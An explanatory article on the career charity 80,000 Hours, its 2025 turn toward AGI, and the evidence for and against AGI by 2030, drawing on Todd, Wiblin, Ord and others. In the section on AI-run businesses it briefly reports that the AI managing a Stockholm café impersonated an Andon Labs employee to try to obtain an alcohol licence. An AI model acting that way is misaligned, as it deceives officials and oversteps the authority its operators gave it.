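# 80,000 Hours, Effective Altruism and the Case for AGI by 2030

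## What 80,000 Hours is and how expectations of AGI moved closer

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. In March 2025 it shifted most of its effort to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. People disagree about whether that date is credible, whether it would justify the shift if it is, and whether effective altruists too readily accept dates from the companies building AGI.

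### The movement and its careers organisation

Effective altruism formed around 2010 among academics and students at Oxford. Its members pay for malaria nets, campaign against factory farming, prepare for pandemics and work on the safety of AI. They also put much effort into cause prioritisation, which means comparing problems to decide where one more person or pound would do the most good. 80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). Because neglectedness counts, a grave problem with millions of people working on it may rank below an obscure one with a few hundred. The organisation also counts the welfare of future generations and weighs possible outcomes by their probability, though it does not take such calculations literally.

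Its founders, Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, were about to graduate from Oxford in 2011 and couldn't find career advice that compared jobs by how much good they did. They presented their early ideas in a lecture that February. According to 80,000 Hours, several people in the audience decided to change their career plans completely, and several asked Todd and MacAskill to start an organisation. It began as a part-time project called High Impact Careers and hired a full-time team in 2012. The current name refers to the number of hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

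80,000 Hours had changed course before the 2025 shift. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From around 2015, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, it favoured direct work instead, especially in research, advocacy and policy.

80,000 Hours now has more than 50 full-time staff, who run a website of guides and career reviews, a podcast of long interviews, a job board, one-to-one advising, documentary-style videos and a headhunting service. As of early 2026, it counted over 10 million readers and had advised more than 7,500 people individually. Over 3,000 people have told it that they significantly changed their career plans because of it and expect to do more good as a result. This last figure is self-reported, so it is better evidence of influence than of good done.

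Niel Bowerman leads the organisation, which announced his appointment in January 2024 (80,000 Hours, 2024). He earlier co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main coordinating bodies. Many of the staff on 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* page also came from EA groups. Todd, a former chief executive, is now president, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Benjamin Todd*. Rob Wiblin founded the podcast and still hosts it.

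By January 2026 the organisation had received about £45 million in donations, including over £20 million from Coefficient Giving, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* page. Coefficient Giving is a foundation that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is a very large giver by the movement's standards, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. Until April 2025, 80,000 Hours was legally a project of Effective Ventures, an umbrella group that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. It is now independent and lists a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy among its first board members.

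80,000 Hours' advice carries unusual weight among effective altruists, many of whom first heard of the movement through the organisation. It describes itself as one of the largest drivers of the community's growth. It also reaches people when they are choosing a job, when a ranking of problems is most likely to change what they do. But most of its audience is outside the movement, and it says it acts on its own views rather than the community's.

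### What "AGI by 2030" means

An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the dates when AGI might arrive. A timeline is "short" if much of that probability falls within about five years. Readers can infer little about someone's distribution from a phrase such as "AGI by 2030 is plausible".

Two people can both truthfully call AGI by 2030 plausible while giving it very different probabilities. In an invented example, Maya gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and Tom gives it 60%. The probability also depends on the definition of AGI. If Tom's 60% was for a system that does most office tasks as well as a competent employee, he might give 35% for one that beats leading specialists at almost every cognitive task, without changing any belief about the technology. Any system that passes the harder test also passes the easier one, but not the other way round, so the stricter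 definition can never have the higher probability by a given date, and usually has a lower one.

Definitions of AGI vary, and Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, has said that it "has become a very sloppy term". Todd uses it for a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. OpenAI has long defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...", though VentureBeat (2025) quotes a looser version from the company, AI systems "generally smarter than humans". In January 2025 TIME described a financial definition in an undisclosed agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer. The agreement reportedly treats AGI as achieved when a system is capable of generating the maximum total profits owed to the earliest investors, then $100 billion. OpenAI did not expect to make a profit until 2029, yet Altman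 told Bloomberg in the same period that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

80,000 Hours has described the timing of AGI in several ways. The announcement of its new direction, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, calls AGI by 2030 "plausible" without giving a percentage. Its standing strategy page describes AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks as likely by 2040 "and potentially much sooner", and a footnote explains that it chose a conservative date so that the page would not become outdated. Todd gives more exact figures in the October 2026 revision of his 80,000 Hours article, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* He puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% and says a probability below 10% for AGI before 2030 would be clearly overconfident. He gives very roughly 40% to a fast scenario, in which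 AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, and warns that his numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. These statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only the word "plausible" could come away with anything from Maya's view to Tom's.

### Expectations before the reasoning models

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, so the concern is much older than the short timelines. Todd has written about AGI since 2014 and recalls that back then it seemed very unlikely to arrive within five years.

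In the early 2020s, many effective altruists relied on forecasts by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that was already the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. In *AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", a looser idea than AGI that means AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He based these estimates on several lines of evidence, three of which had their own probabilities.

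| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

The survey was about human-level machine intelligence, and Karnofsky noted that a minority of respondents, who were given slightly different wording, gave much later dates. In the report "Biological anchors", Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model roughly the size of the human brain to do the most difficult work that people do, and when somebody would be able to afford it. The semi-informative priors use only how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how many researchers and how much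 computing power they have put into it, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. They do not take into account what AI systems can do.

*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises Cotra's forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. So even then, the movement's best-known model gave a date around 2030 about the same chance that Todd now considers the lower limit of a reasonable view. Some people expected AI sooner, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He rejected Cotra's method but offered few numbers of his own.

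### Late 2024 and early 2025

During 2024 many observers thought that progress was slowing, because each larger language model seemed to bring a smaller gain. That autumn OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical puzzles, and strengthen the patterns that led to correct solutions. In December OpenAI presented a successor, o3, and Altman spoke of the "next phase" of AI (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results in January 2025.

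Within weeks of this, the heads of three leading AI companies named nearer dates or spoke with more confidence. Altman wrote on his blog on 5 January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", but did not say when. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had until recently been unsure whether AI could surpass human abilities at all. The Decoder quotes him in early 2025 as still uncertain, but with the uncertainty "greatly reduced", and as relatively confident about the next two or three years. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, he said he did not know whether AI that beats people at almost everything would come in 2027, and thought it might take longer, though not much longer, according to The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind changed his estimate most clearly, from "as soon as 10 years"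 away in autumn 2024 to "probably 3–5 years away" by January 2025.

Not everyone in the field came to expect AGI so soon. TIME's report on Altman's post also quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who denied that AGI was basically a solved problem. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in the same report that any categorical declaration about AGI on today's hardware was ungrounded. In the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, with more than 2,700 participants, the combined estimate was a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027.

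The three chief executives have since gone further. In January 2026, Amodei said that if the exponential trend continued, AI would overtake people at practically every task, and that this "cannot possibly be more than a few years" away. He published a long essay that month, which is the subject of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026, Hassabis said of AGI, "We're only a few years out now". A month later, Altman said, "We are, like, in the singularity now", referring to a supposed point at which technological change escapes human control.

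### From the change of strategy to December 2026

Expectations did not simply shorten after early 2025. They lengthened for some months and then shortened again.

- March 2025: 80,000 Hours announced its new focus, describing AGI by 2030 as "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago". It kept its existing material online but stopped planning new articles on unrelated problems. Todd set out the case for the date in an article with the title "The case for AGI by 2030".
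- October 2025: The mood had turned. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, were too unreliable for most users, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that making them work would take another decade. Wiblin began preparing a video on why so many experts now expected AGI later than they had a year before.
- December 2025: Programmers found that Claude Opus 4.5, a new Anthropic model, could finish sizeable software projects with little help. Karpathy reversed his view within two months of stating it.
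- Early 2026: Wiblin released the video, by which time opinion had swung back towards shorter timelines.
- July 2026: He recorded a second review, Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calling the first perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".
- October 2026: Todd revised his article, partly because AI had advanced in mathematics faster than he had forecast. The new title is a question, "Will we have AGI by 2030?"

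## Benjamin Todd's argument that AGI could arrive by 2030

Todd's argument is mostly an extrapolation. He asks what has made AI better since 2019, how long companies can keep supplying more of it, and what AI could do by the time they can't. Both versions of his 80,000 Hours article rest on the same four premises:

1. Four things drive AI progress: larger training runs, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, longer thinking time, and software that turns a model into an agent.
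2. Companies can keep all four going until at least 2028.
3. If the trends hold, AI will complete projects that take people weeks or months, and will speed up AI research itself.
4. Computing power and the research workforce can't grow at today's rates much beyond 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows.

Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030. The limits on growth make AGI more likely to arrive in the next few years than in the years after them, but how likely that is depends mostly on what AI can do if the trends hold.

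### What drives progress

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer feeds trillions of pieces of data, mostly text, into a network of billions of numbers, and adjusts those numbers so that the network predicts missing text better. More computing power allows a larger network and more data, and performance has risen fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power. Developers then use reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the method behind reasoning models such as o1. They can also train a model's successor on its correct solutions, which makes them less dependent on the limited supply of human writing.

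Thinking time is the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question. As OpenAI increased o1's thinking time to 100 times the normal amount, the model's accuracy on coding problems kept rising. Todd estimates that the AI systems that solved one of the Millennium problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, thought for the equivalent of about a thousand human years. Agent software, or scaffolding, gives a model memory and tools so that it can plan, act, check the results and revise the plan.

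Small gains in reliability matter a lot for agents. If booking a hotel takes 20 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole booking succeeds 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. This may be why agents went from nearly useless to very useful within a few months in late 2025. But the calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the booking and that steps fail independently, whereas real failures cluster. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do: among tasks where a model succeeds half the time overall, it completes about a third every time, a third sometimes and a third never. Extra attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

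### Whether the drivers can last until 2028

Developers have increased the computing power behind the largest training runs more than 4x a year. Better algorithms make each unit of computing power about 3x more effective every year. Todd multiplies the two to get 12x annual growth in "effective compute". He also says the chips that trained GPT-4 in three months could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 about 300,000 times over.

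These figures are not quite consistent. Growth of 12x a year gives about 249,000x over five years, which is close to 300,000x, but only about 20,700x over four. In the 2025 audio version of *The Case for AGI by 2030*, Todd says the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took "just four years", which would require about 23x a year. The revised article omits the interval. The error has little effect on the forecast, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and five more years at 12x would give roughly 300,000 times its effective compute in 2028. But it means the earlier gain was either smaller than Todd says or faster than his growth rates imply.

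A lack of money is unlikely to stop this before 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic projected that a model of that size would cost about $10 billion to train, and Google, Microsoft and Meta each earn $50–100 billion a year in profit.

By late 2025 there were better reasons for doubt. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking, which companies must pay for again with every question. Companies could afford to go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to go to 100 minutes for ordinary questions. Reinforcement learning also looked expensive, because a model may write hundreds of pages on a problem and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher and co-founder of effective altruism, estimated that this method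 might be a millionth as efficient as pretraining. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, cited Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already had would take about five times the world's annual electricity generation.

The objection about thinking time is now much weaker. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed METR's tasks and found that the cost of using AI had stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person, even as the tasks got longer. Models think for longer largely because people give them bigger tasks. This is one analysis of one benchmark, but it led Wiblin to partly withdraw his earlier argument in July 2026. Pretraining also still improves models. Anthropic's Mythos, reportedly about five times as large as its predecessors, delivered about six months' worth of progress in three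 months, and progress returned to the old trend in the following two months.

Reinforcement learning is more of a problem for Todd's argument. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could expand it extremely fast. It now uses the majority, and Todd accepts that it can only grow as fast as total training compute. He expects researchers to find something new to scale up. They have done so every year or two, which is a decent but short track record.

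### From longer tasks to faster research

Todd's main evidence about future AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measures each task's length by how long it takes human experts. At 50% success, GPT-2 could do tasks of a few seconds, GPT-4 could do tasks of a few minutes, and the best models of September 2026 could do tasks of more than 16 hours, beyond METR's original scale. At 80% success, those models managed about three hours. The horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since.

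A working month is about 167 hours, nearly six doublings from three hours. At four months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in August 2028 and year-long tasks in late 2029. At the older, slower rate, it would reach them in early 2030 and early 2032. Todd uses the faster rate and attributes it to reinforcement learning, which can no longer grow faster than the other drivers of AI progress.

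Another problem is that METR compares AI with human experts who are new to each piece of software. Wiblin thinks that someone who knew the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, it would make the projected dates about 13 months later at the faster rate. Ord raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI.

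Todd also extrapolates revenue, since companies won't pay large sums for AI that doesn't help them. The leading AI developers earn around $100 billion a year at current rates, and their combined revenue has more than tripled annually for over four years. Four more years of growth at about 3.2x a year would bring it to about $10 trillion, just under a tenth of world output. Todd guesses that only AI able to do most remote work could earn that much. At 5.5x a year, the rate he gives for 2026 through September, revenue would reach that level in 2.7 years.

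Todd accepts that this growth would slow if AI stopped getting more capable, though it could speed up as AI comes closer to replacing workers outright. The extrapolation therefore depends partly on the progress it is meant to predict.

The faster rate also comes from only nine months of data, and growth over such a short period can be misleading. Wiblin calculated in July that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal the world's current GDP by early 2028. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful now, but much weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

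AGI by 2030 becomes much more likely if AI speeds up AI research, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported gain in coding speed rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the true gain at AI companies is about 2x today. If the trend continues, the group expects a 20x gain in 2028, which in its model is enough for AI progress to start accelerating noticeably. Todd thinks the loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one.

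But Todd himself points out that faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If a software engineer spends half the working day coding and AI makes that part ten times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a day, so output rises to about 1.8 times its original level. Making coding 20 times faster raises this to 1.9 times, and instant coding would only double output. To speed up the work a lot, AI has to take over much of the other half too.

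In July, Wiblin (2026) interviewed Ord about this in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Ord argued that researchers also have to choose experiments, spot the important conceptual problems and invent new designs, and that AI hasn't shown it can do these things. Even if it could, progress might level off as the problems got harder. Some evidence from Anthropic supports his doubt. In cases where its researchers later judged that they had gone in the wrong direction, Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time, compared with 20% where they thought they had chosen well. AI systems judged the suggestions in both cases.

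A shortage of chips for experiments could also hold back a fully automated laboratory. Wiblin thinks automation might only double the pace of research or might increase it 10- or 20-fold, and that nobody knows which.

Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress, which is a more demanding standard than AGI. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than 100. He thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion in AI's abilities, though he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

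### Messy tasks

Todd considers the strongest objection to be that AI may struggle with work that is ill-defined, needs a lot of context, runs for months and has no quick check of success. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check answers immediately. Ord says that an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. 80,000 Hours (2025) gave the example of medicine, where AI can already make an accurate diagnosis but guiding a patient through six months of treatment is harder.

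If AI stays poor at messy work, it will remain a tool, however good it gets at mathematics. Revenue would also stop growing once AI had automated the checkable tasks, and companies would struggle to pay for larger models. So the objection casts doubt on later growth in computing power as well as on AI's move from coding to other jobs.

In early 2025, people in the industry hoped that training models on mathematics and code would make them better at everything else. Wiblin said in January 2026 that this mostly hadn't happened. The reasoning models got much better at logic but still couldn't reliably book a flight. He thought that if the newest agents were an exception, it was because Anthropic had trained them directly on such tasks.

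Todd replies that AI is also improving at messy work, though from a lower base. Judging a business strategy is easier than inventing one, so AI can grade attempts that no simple program could check. METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's analysis was "all garbage" after the first few sentences. In May he said that agents were doing work in hours or days that had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance weeks or months.

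The experiments in Wiblin's July 2026 review are the best test of the objection so far. They range from well-defined office tasks to real businesses.

| Test | What the AI does | Result by July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | AI graders prefer the human's answer less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier; a good human could make over $60,000 |
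| AI Village | Real-world projects, such as fundraising and events | $2,000 raised for charity; 23 people at a live event |
| Café in Stockholm | Manages suppliers, permits and two baristas | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Manages stock, staff and daily operations | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |
| AA-Briefcase | Month-long office projects with thousands of files | The best model finishes everything in about 3% of tasks |

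AI's results in running businesses have been far more mixed than its results in coding. The café's AI found an electricity supplier and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. It impersonated an employee of Andon Labs, the company behind both businesses, to try to get an alcohol licence. In San Francisco, the AI handled most daily operations but almost entirely neglected long-term strategy.

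These losses would be more informative if a human manager had run a similar business for comparison. Most new cafés fail anyway, and much of the shop's money went on rent. The 3% figure also uses a strict standard, counting only projects in which the model got everything right. Still, the experiments make it hard to believe that a model that is good at coding will automatically be good at running things.

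It is unclear whether the gap between models' performance on clean and messy work is closing, because no existing test compares how fast they are improving on each. Takings on the simulated vending machine rose tenfold in a year, and Wiblin describes the models as having gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure".

Wiblin counted only the messy-task results as evidence for a later AGI. He counted useful agents, fast revenue growth, Anthropic's reported speedups, Mythos and the lower cost of thinking time as evidence for an earlier one, and overall he shortened his timeline by about a year. In January he had called fully automated AI research imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he moved those dates to 2027 and 2028, though he still saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

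### Benchmarks and learning

In 2025 James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, criticized the use of benchmarks more broadly. He was answering a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, but the criticism applies to Todd as well. Fodor argued that AI researchers, unlike psychologists, seldom check that a test predicts wider ability before they rely on it. Models may have seen the questions in training, or may use shortcuts that fail on harder versions. On one new mathematics test, a single model scored 25% and all the others less than 5%. Fodor also knew of no case in which a language model had significantly accelerated any part of science. Moorhouse agreed that models with good benchmark scores don't necessarily do well at real work.

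Bouchard argued that a system with many skills isn't generally intelligent if it learned them inefficiently. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play, in addition to records of human games, to reach the top league of the video game StarCraft II. Even if professional players had spent two-thirds of their first 35 years on the game, an absurdly high figure, they would have learned it more than 2,500 times faster. Many skills, such as psychotherapy, have few recordings to learn from, and conditions keep changing. Bouchard therefore put the probability of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

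Progress in 2026 has overturned part of this. Bouchard wrote that no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. 80,000 Hours reports that in October AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of them open for decades. Models can't have memorised these answers, because nobody had found them. This progress has also overturned Fodor's doubt about science, at least for mathematics. His doubt about jobs has held up better, and Ord adds that AI has not yet invented a new branch of mathematics or shown that it can choose which questions are worth asking.

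The point about learning also partly holds. Todd lists the inability to learn from little data, or to keep learning on the job, among the biggest weaknesses of current systems. But agents became useful in late 2025 without any visible progress on either, so a good deal of valuable work evidently doesn't require it, though AGI might. Odds of 1 in 1,000 would make sense only if it were nearly certain that nobody will solve the problem or find a way round it in six years, and I see nothing in the argument that supports that.

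### Limits around 2030

AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd thinks that from 2029 ASML's output might allow only 20% more chips a year. With chips also becoming 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 1.5x a year. Supply is already tight. Wiblin notes that the cost of renting a 2022 chip rose 50% in the first half of 2026, when it would normally have fallen.

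Electricity and the supply of researchers also limit AI's growth. AI chips may use 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold expansion would need about 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and there aren't enough talented researchers for many more tenfold increases.

If effective compute grows 12x a year, it grows 144x in two years. If computing power grows only 1.5x a year while algorithms still improve 3x, the same gain takes 3.3 years. If algorithms also slow to 1.5x, which is likely because researchers need computing power for their experiments, it takes about six years. Progress would slow markedly but continue, and AGI could still arrive in the 2030s. Trillions of dollars in AI revenue could also pay for more factories and power stations than Todd's estimates assume.

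### How Todd's probabilities changed

In March 2025 Todd gave roughly even odds to AI having transformative effects by around 2030 and to a slowdown, though he said his figure for the first could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. In October 2026, assuming no major pause in AI development, he gave 40% to a fast scenario within the next few years, 30% to a medium one before 2036, and 30% to everything else.

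The drop from 50% to 40% does not show that he had become more sceptical. His estimate varies by much more than that from day to day, and the earlier split was a deliberate simplification that had no separate category for AGI in the early 2030s. AI had also beaten some of his forecasts in the meantime. The revision weakens his case against AGI in one respect, because it no longer cites new research insights as a prime example of messy work that AI would find hard, as he did in 2025.

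Todd's lower limit of 10% for AGI before 2030, which appears in both versions, is easier to defend than the 40%. Going below 10% would require confidence that the trends will break very soon or that AI will stay bad at messy work for years, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't justify that. The choice between 15% and 40% depends mostly on a guess about how quickly AI will improve at jobs like running the café.

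## Whether short timelines justify putting AI first

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours judged that a plausible chance of AGI by 2030 was reason enough to reorganise, and admitted that it was "taking a bet". Much of the criticism on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, questioned whether the bet was wise rather than the 2030 date.

### What changed

80,000 Hours keeps its old material online, but it judges new work by how much it helps AI go better, rather than by how much it is about AI. A piece on how AI could worsen the risk of pandemics would therefore still qualify.

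The job board still lists other work, but staff set a higher bar for it. They said this would mostly affect global health, animal welfare and climate, where they would spend less time looking for openings. They still counted pandemic preparedness and nuclear security as relevant.

About 12 of the 80,000 Hours podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 focused on AI, and staff tentatively expected about 80% to do so over the next two years. If the number of episodes stayed the same, those on other topics would fall from about 26 a year to about eight. The forecast covered only the podcast, so it doesn't show how much of 80,000 Hours' other published work would focus on AI.

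By 2026 the advice was more urgent, but it covered a wide range of jobs. Todd published a book that year, also called *80,000 Hours*, and discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His top recommendations are to prevent humans from losing control of AI systems and to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands. He said that the book's method works for any cause and that his own ranking of problems takes up little of the book. He wants more people in operations, communications and policy, and thinks many could move into such roles within a couple of months. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed him, summarises the steps as taking a short course, asking people at the organisations you want to join what they need, applying widely, and producing a piece of work to show them.

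### What the date adds to the argument

The case for the change combines four claims: that AGI by 2030 is plausible, that laws and norms for it are not yet fixed, that few people work on the risks, and that 80,000 Hours can move more people into that work. The 2030 date explains the urgency of the change much better than it explains why 80,000 Hours ranks AI first, which it has done since 2016.

Some evidence suggests that the work is still short of people. According to Qureshi's summary, METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff to take on one or two a quarter. At that rate, getting through them all would take roughly four to eight years, longer than Todd's fast scenario allows.

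The claim that more people would help is harder to establish. Geoffrey Miller, a Forum commenter, saw no credible path to a safe AGI and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop its development. Staff said they were less pessimistic than Miller about safety and more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to stop, but that work on a pause was within their remit. Todd now lists building political support for a possible pause among the top three ways to help without changing jobs.

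Another commenter, zdgroff, works on AI full time but doubted that it should crowd out other causes. He argued that ranking it above global health or animal welfare probably requires longtermism, the view that people should give heavy weight to the welfare of future generations. Short timelines weaken this objection, because an AI catastrophe in 2030 would kill people alive today. Even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. But to compare AI work with malaria nets, you also need to know how much one more person or pound reduces that chance. One commenter suggested, with a question mark after the figure, that campaigning for a pause might cost about $1 per year of healthy life saved.

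Todd argues more directly that short timelines make the flexibility to switch causes less valuable. Around 2016 he thought he could do more good by building effective altruism than by working on AI himself, partly because a community devoted to doing good in general can switch causes when it learns more. If AGI arrives soon, the community has less time to do that.

### Fast payoffs and slow ones

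Short AGI timelines matter most for work that takes years to produce results. Suppose Plan A does one unit of good soon, while Plan B does two units in eight years but none if AI transforms the world first. B's expected value is two units times the chance that AI doesn't transform the world within those eight years, so B beats A only if that chance is above 50%.

The table compares Todd's October 2026 probabilities with those of an invented sceptic. It assumes that half of the medium scenario comes too early for B.

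| | Todd | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast scenario, within a few years | 40% | 10% |
| Medium scenario, before 2036 | 30% | 30% |
| Everything else | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that B has eight years | 45% | 75% |
| Expected good from A | 1 | 1 |
| Expected good from B | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Todd should choose A and the sceptic should choose B, but Todd's result is close. If he moved six percentage points from the fast scenario to "everything else", B would be the better choice, and his estimates swing by more than that from day to day. If B yielded three units instead of two, he should choose it even with his current forecast.

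Real careers can differ by much more than that. Todd told 80,000 Hours that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. If the multiple is ten, a 45% chance of being ready in time is worth 4.5 units, compared with one unit for acting now. He therefore thinks younger people should often plan for AGI in the early 2030s, accepting that they may be too late, while established people can concentrate on the fast scenario.

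Working early also has an advantage, because fewer people are doing it then. Todd says the best year to aim for is when the rising curve of a person's abilities crosses the falling curve of the value of help. More precisely, it is the year when the value of help starts to fall faster, in percentage terms, than the person's abilities rise.

Nothing in this example favours AI as a cause. Malaria nets protect people as soon as they are hung, while a PhD in AI safety takes years, so timing alone favours the nets. They would lose some of their value if a catastrophe followed, since most of a rescued child's life would come after 2030. The case for AI has to rest on the size of the risk and how far people can reduce it.

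### Planning for a spread of dates, or for next year

Toby Ord thinks people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that when well-informed people keep disagreeing, a reasonable forecast has to cover a wide range of years. Many individual forecasts already do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, considers 2028 the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

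Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. The book came out in time, and people who now work on those risks tell him it inspired them.

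A later date for AGI would also change which work is useful. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one more change of president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may make far more of its own chips. Ord therefore wants fewer plans that depend on today's politics and more effort on founding research fields and training students. He thinks the world does too little to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk put too little into work that needs five years or more.

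A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* accepted the wide range of dates for AGI but still thought most people should focus on the early ones, partly because doing so would do little harm if AGI came later. Another reader doubted this, since AI companies use the same early dates to justify pushing ahead.

Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, wants people to work much faster. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. Its main new evidence is a November report by METR on how far AI has sped up research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that won't produce results in time, and should instead press AI companies or the state of California for a pause, or much slower development,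 within 6 to 12 months. If a severe enough AI incident happens first, Jurkovic wants them to lobby the federal government too. Jurkovic thinks technical people outside the companies should prioritize finding ways to measure AI progress and gathering evidence of the risks.

On that forecast, a project that produces results in early 2028 loses about half its value, and Ord's five-year book loses more. But Jurkovic's forecasts have changed a lot. An earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, assumed a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026, Jurkovic changed this to the end of 2029 and called the original predictions for 2025 "a bit too bullish". In November, Jurkovic moved it back to around the end of 2027, according to another note on the same post.

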